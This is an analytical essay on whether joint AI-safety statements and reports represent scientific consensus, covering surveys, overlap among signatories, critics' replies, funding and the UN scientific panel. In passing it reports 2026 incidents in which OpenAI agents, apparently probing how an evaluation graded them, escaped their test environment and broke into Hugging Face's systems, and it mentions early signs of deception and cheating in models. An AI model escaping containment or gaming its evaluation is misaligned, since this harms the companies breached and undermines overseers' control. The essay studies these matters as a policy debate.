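The surveys match the documents most closely on the need for safety research. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, although respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The AAAI result also suggests support for prioritizing this research. So the basic premise of the Singapore Consensus, that safety research needs more effort, probably has wide support in the field.

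Support for regulation is less clear. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more of it. But people who want more regulation may not want governments to license advanced models or shut down any system that crosses a red line, and none of the results above shows how many researchers would accept those demands.

The AAAI survey also includes a result less favourable to the signatories. Of its respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The *Science* paper had urged governments to prepare for such powerful systems within this decade or the next. Both views could be right, since new methods might succeed where scaling alone does not. The AAAI answers also predate the rapid progress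 of 2026, and they may come from fewer than the survey's 475 respondents. Respondents could choose their topics, and only 36% of them answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

#### How separate are the surveys from the lists?

The surveys are not completely separate from the network. Jan Brauner co-wrote both the 2023 survey and the *Science* paper, and Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, another co-author of the survey, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. This does not make the respondents part of the network, but it is a reason to look closely at the wording of the questions. O'Donovan and colleagues also take a position, criticising the AI safety field for putting speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones.

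The overlap is larger in the Delphi study, which lists many of its participants as co-authors. Its co-authors include six of the 33 writers of the 2026 Report and Brian Tse, who sits on the Singapore steering committee. None of the ten recurring people is among its named participants. Its anonymous rounds can also reduce the pressure to conform found in a meeting that ends in a joint statement, because nobody has to contradict a Turing Award winner in person. They cannot remove the influence of having read the same papers for years.

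### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, a larger group of scientists jointly called for an international body to set standards for containment, meaning the measures that keep an AI system inside its test environment, and to maintain a register of serious failures, which would eventually become public. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the signatories came from 34 countries. Until such a body existed, they wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Like the London signatories six months earlier, they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

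The letter followed a series of incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of companies including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) reports that David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said the drafters had first talked to people in both the AI and security communities.

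This is better evidence of wide support than another IDAIS statement would be. About seven times as many people signed it as signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, and the drafters consulted a second field, whose members may have reached their views in a different way. The signatories were also reacting to documented failures, which outsiders can examine. But Bengio and Hinton are again among the signatories, and so is Russell, according to EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026). Nearly 70 of the signatories, about one in six, are Canadian, which suggests that personal networks still played a part.

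The letter is also narrow. Someone can favor a register of containment failures without believing that AI might end humanity, so the 400 names add little support for the broader warnings in the *Science* paper or the Oxford statement.

Above all, the signatories selected themselves, and self-selected groups can differ greatly from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in the 2023 survey. Differences in wording and timing may explain part of that gap, but the people who came were probably also unusually worried. Nobody knows how many scientists saw the open letter and decided not to sign, so there is no comparison group for its signatories. Yann LeCun,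 who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign it.

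## What do critics object to, and what is the reply?

No one appears to have published a criticism of this overlap. Critics have instead objected to open letters about AI risk and to the AI safety field in general. In May 2023, for example, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critics replied that AI was already doing harm by amplifying bias, exploiting workers and consuming resources, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

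Some of this criticism applies to the four sets of documents better than the rest. If the organisers of one letter pick like-minded people, the problem gets worse when those people also oversee the next three documents. But the number of lists its authors appear on doesn't affect whether a claim about AI is wrong.

### Do the organisers pick people who already agree?

IDAIS largely drew scientists who already took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and the organisers were open about it. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI said that one purpose of the first meeting was to prevent "worst-case outcomes", including human extinction. A scientist who thinks that AI could never cause extinction had little reason to go.

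The objection is much weaker against the Report, because the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University worked on it. Both had already contributed to the 2025 edition, according to the university's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

They set out their position in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian visions, which tend to treat AI like a separate species. A "normal" technology can still change almost everything, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, rather than any specific prediction. They also reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could go from roughly human ability to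 far beyond it in a very short time.

The security incidents of 2026, above all the Hugging Face break-in, tested this view. In that break-in, hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also reject what they describe as the AI safety community's view that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

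On other points they have moved towards the signatories. They call for urgent technical and policy measures, and they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Their main remaining disagreement with the safety community is about priorities. They expect extra money to do more good in control, which limits what an agent can do, than in alignment, which tries to give it the right aims. Even before these incidents, Kapoor had looked for policies that both sides could support in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), written with colleagues who had worked on "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

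Their work on the Report shows that its organisers did not exclude sceptics, but not that either man agrees with the section on loss of control. Readers also can't tell which passages either of them changed. The 2025 edition states that its experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Knott quotes this passage in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of university slides.

A critic could call a few sceptics among more than a hundred contributors a token presence. But a review of evidence depends less on how many contributors hold each view than on whether any of them knows that a study is weak. IDAIS has less protection against weak evidence, since neither Narayanan nor Kapoor signed any of its first four statements.

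### What about eminent researchers who disagree?

The most prominent critic is Yann LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun considers the recent incidents "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

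LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He argued that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

He also told Forlini that many people who work in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. His main example was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and he gave no evidence about Yao, Zhang or the other scientists on these lists. Even if he is right about some people's motives, their arguments could still be correct.

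His engineering argument is stronger. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts also think the incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Bengio's best reply came some months before the Hugging Face break-in. He told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, but that there was now empirical evidence of them, such as early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models.

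The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. If bad engineering caused the incidents, better engineering standards are the obvious remedy, and the signatories of the October 2026 letter asked for them. LeCun's comparison with jets also depends on safety standards. The two sides disagree mainly about whether containment that would have worked in the summer of 2026 will still work on much more capable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic, provided companies and governments invest enough in containment. The incidents can't settle this, because the failure of a badly built sandbox is weak evidence about how well a good one would hold.

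#### A rival list

Critics have signed a joint statement too. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out in October 2023, the same month as the first IDAIS statement, and has 1,821 signatures, including those of LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher. It argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI models can protect society is "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power. The licences that the *Science* paper proposed for exceptionally capable systems might do this if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

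The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, and wrote that they held different views on how developers should release them. Three of them, Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, are Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report, and two are researchers from Bengio's institute, Mila. Bengio shares part of the concern. He told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to protect monopolies, or politicians could use it to hold on to power.

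The openness statement has almost a hundred times as many signatures as the Oxford statement, so anyone judging the debate by the number of signatures would have to side with Mozilla.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Critics object that money, talent and attention spent on unlikely catastrophes are no longer available to people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They also describe a complaint in the other direction, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

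Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a milder version of the objection. They see three drawbacks in tying AI safety closely to existential risk:

- It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons.
- The public may come to think that the field is only about extinction.
- People who doubt the extinction scenarios may resist safety measures in general.

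Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic literature and followed references from 11 influential papers to find out what AI safety researchers study. They found 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383. The largest group was about noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual cases in data that can make systems fail. Only some of the papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering that people already do for aircraft and medicines.

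Their method favours this conclusion. One of their search terms was "robust", a word common in papers on noisy data. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears, and their search ended in November 2023. Still, they show that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction. The recurring signatories are part of this wider field too. Russell co-wrote at least three of the 11 papers, one of them with Tegmark.

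Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh emphasise that existential risk remains an important subject. Kasirzadeh later joined the writing group of the 2026 Report, which therefore included a critic of the framing as well as a sceptic about the risk.

#### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller measured this with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

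They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The links between the two were fragile, with 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose to 90.7%.

Individual researchers may be less divided than these figures suggest. By the study's classification, 51% of authors in the network matched keywords from both fields. The study also measured co-authorship rather than money or attention, so it can't show that one field takes either from the other. Even if the two communities are separate, both could be growing.

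#### The Report's change of scope

The Report offers more direct evidence of displacement, since its 2026 edition dropped environmental impacts, privacy, bias and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including one by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader remit.

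The Report still discusses present harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. But it no longer assesses bias, which is one of the central subjects of AI ethics. The division of labour is a good reply if the UN panel covers the missing subjects equally well. According to Mila, the panel released its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs. He is therefore in a good position to make the two assessments fit together, but his judgement also shapes both.

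### Who is missing, and who pays?

All ten recurring people are based in Canada, the United States or China, and even the second Singapore meeting included people from only 13 countries. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's IMDA defended the first Singapore Consensus as a living document that would change with feedback from governments, industry and civil society. They agreed that research should take regional needs into account, and gave the example of Singapore's challenge to test AI models in regional languages with experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The challenge helps with testing but does not give those countries a seat on the steering committee.

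The Report's organisers have a better answer in its Expert Advisory Panel, whose nominating countries include Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But the panel only comments on drafts, and the group that writes them is much less international. None of the 2026 edition's 33 writers lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only Ng, of Concordia AI, has a Chinese affiliation.

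#### Funding

IDAIS responds to questions about money by saying that the Safe AI Forum takes none from corporate AI labs. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't identify the forum's funders. While the forum was still part of FAR.AI, it was a "fiscally sponsored project", according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, so FAR.AI could receive donations on its behalf.

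However, people from AI companies have also signed the statements. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Their signatures are hard to interpret because they were endorsing limits on their own industry, but large developers can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive.

Philanthropists fund much of the rest. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, owes most of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, named the institute among its first donors, along with Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tegmark and Bengio both sit on the Singapore steering committee.

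Donors who fear catastrophe may make researchers who share that fear more visible by paying for more staff and meetings. This worry is more plausible than the idea that anyone was paid to hold an opinion. Bengio, for example, was warning about extreme risks well before LawZero existed. Critics receive philanthropic money too. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme supported Kasirzadeh's work on *AI Safety for Everyone* and gave a fellowship to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who signed in Oxford and Beijing.

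#### The UN panel as a comparison

The UN, by contrast, chose its scientific panel through an open call in autumn 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

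Of the ten recurring people, only Bengio is among the 40 on the UN's *Panel Members* page. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report. Eight members come from African countries, and only seven from the United States, Canada, Britain, China and Singapore combined. China's two members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang. A broader search therefore produced an almost entirely different group, which then elected Bengio as a co-chair alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, who had signed Mozilla's openness statement.

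The absence of the other nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because some may not have applied and the limit of two per country would have kept most of them out anyway. The UN's method also has problems. Its panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, so it relies on disclosure, whereas the Safe AI Forum refuses the labs' money. Governments can also contest an official body. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports an objection that the panel's mandate was too broad.

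### Why keep inviting the same people?

The organisers' best argument is that scientists from rival countries need time to learn to trust each other. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. About thirty people attended the first one in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

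He also argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies and governments racing to develop it. Gardels is not neutral, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. "Disinterested" is also too strong for a group that has included the head of an AI company. But the comparison does explain the drawback of turnover. A Chinese scientist may speak more frankly to Russell at a fifth meeting than to a stranger at a first one, and new participants would have to build that trust themselves.

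An August 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, co-written by the IDAIS signatory Robert Trager, says that experience with problems such as climate change suggests that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. People who know the earlier documents can build that picture faster.

A critic can accept all of this and still object to the word "consensus". Organisers should bring back the same people to build trust, but they should ask others if they want to find out what scientists in general think. Pugwash was useful without representing the world's physicists, though it took time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and IDAIS is only three years old.
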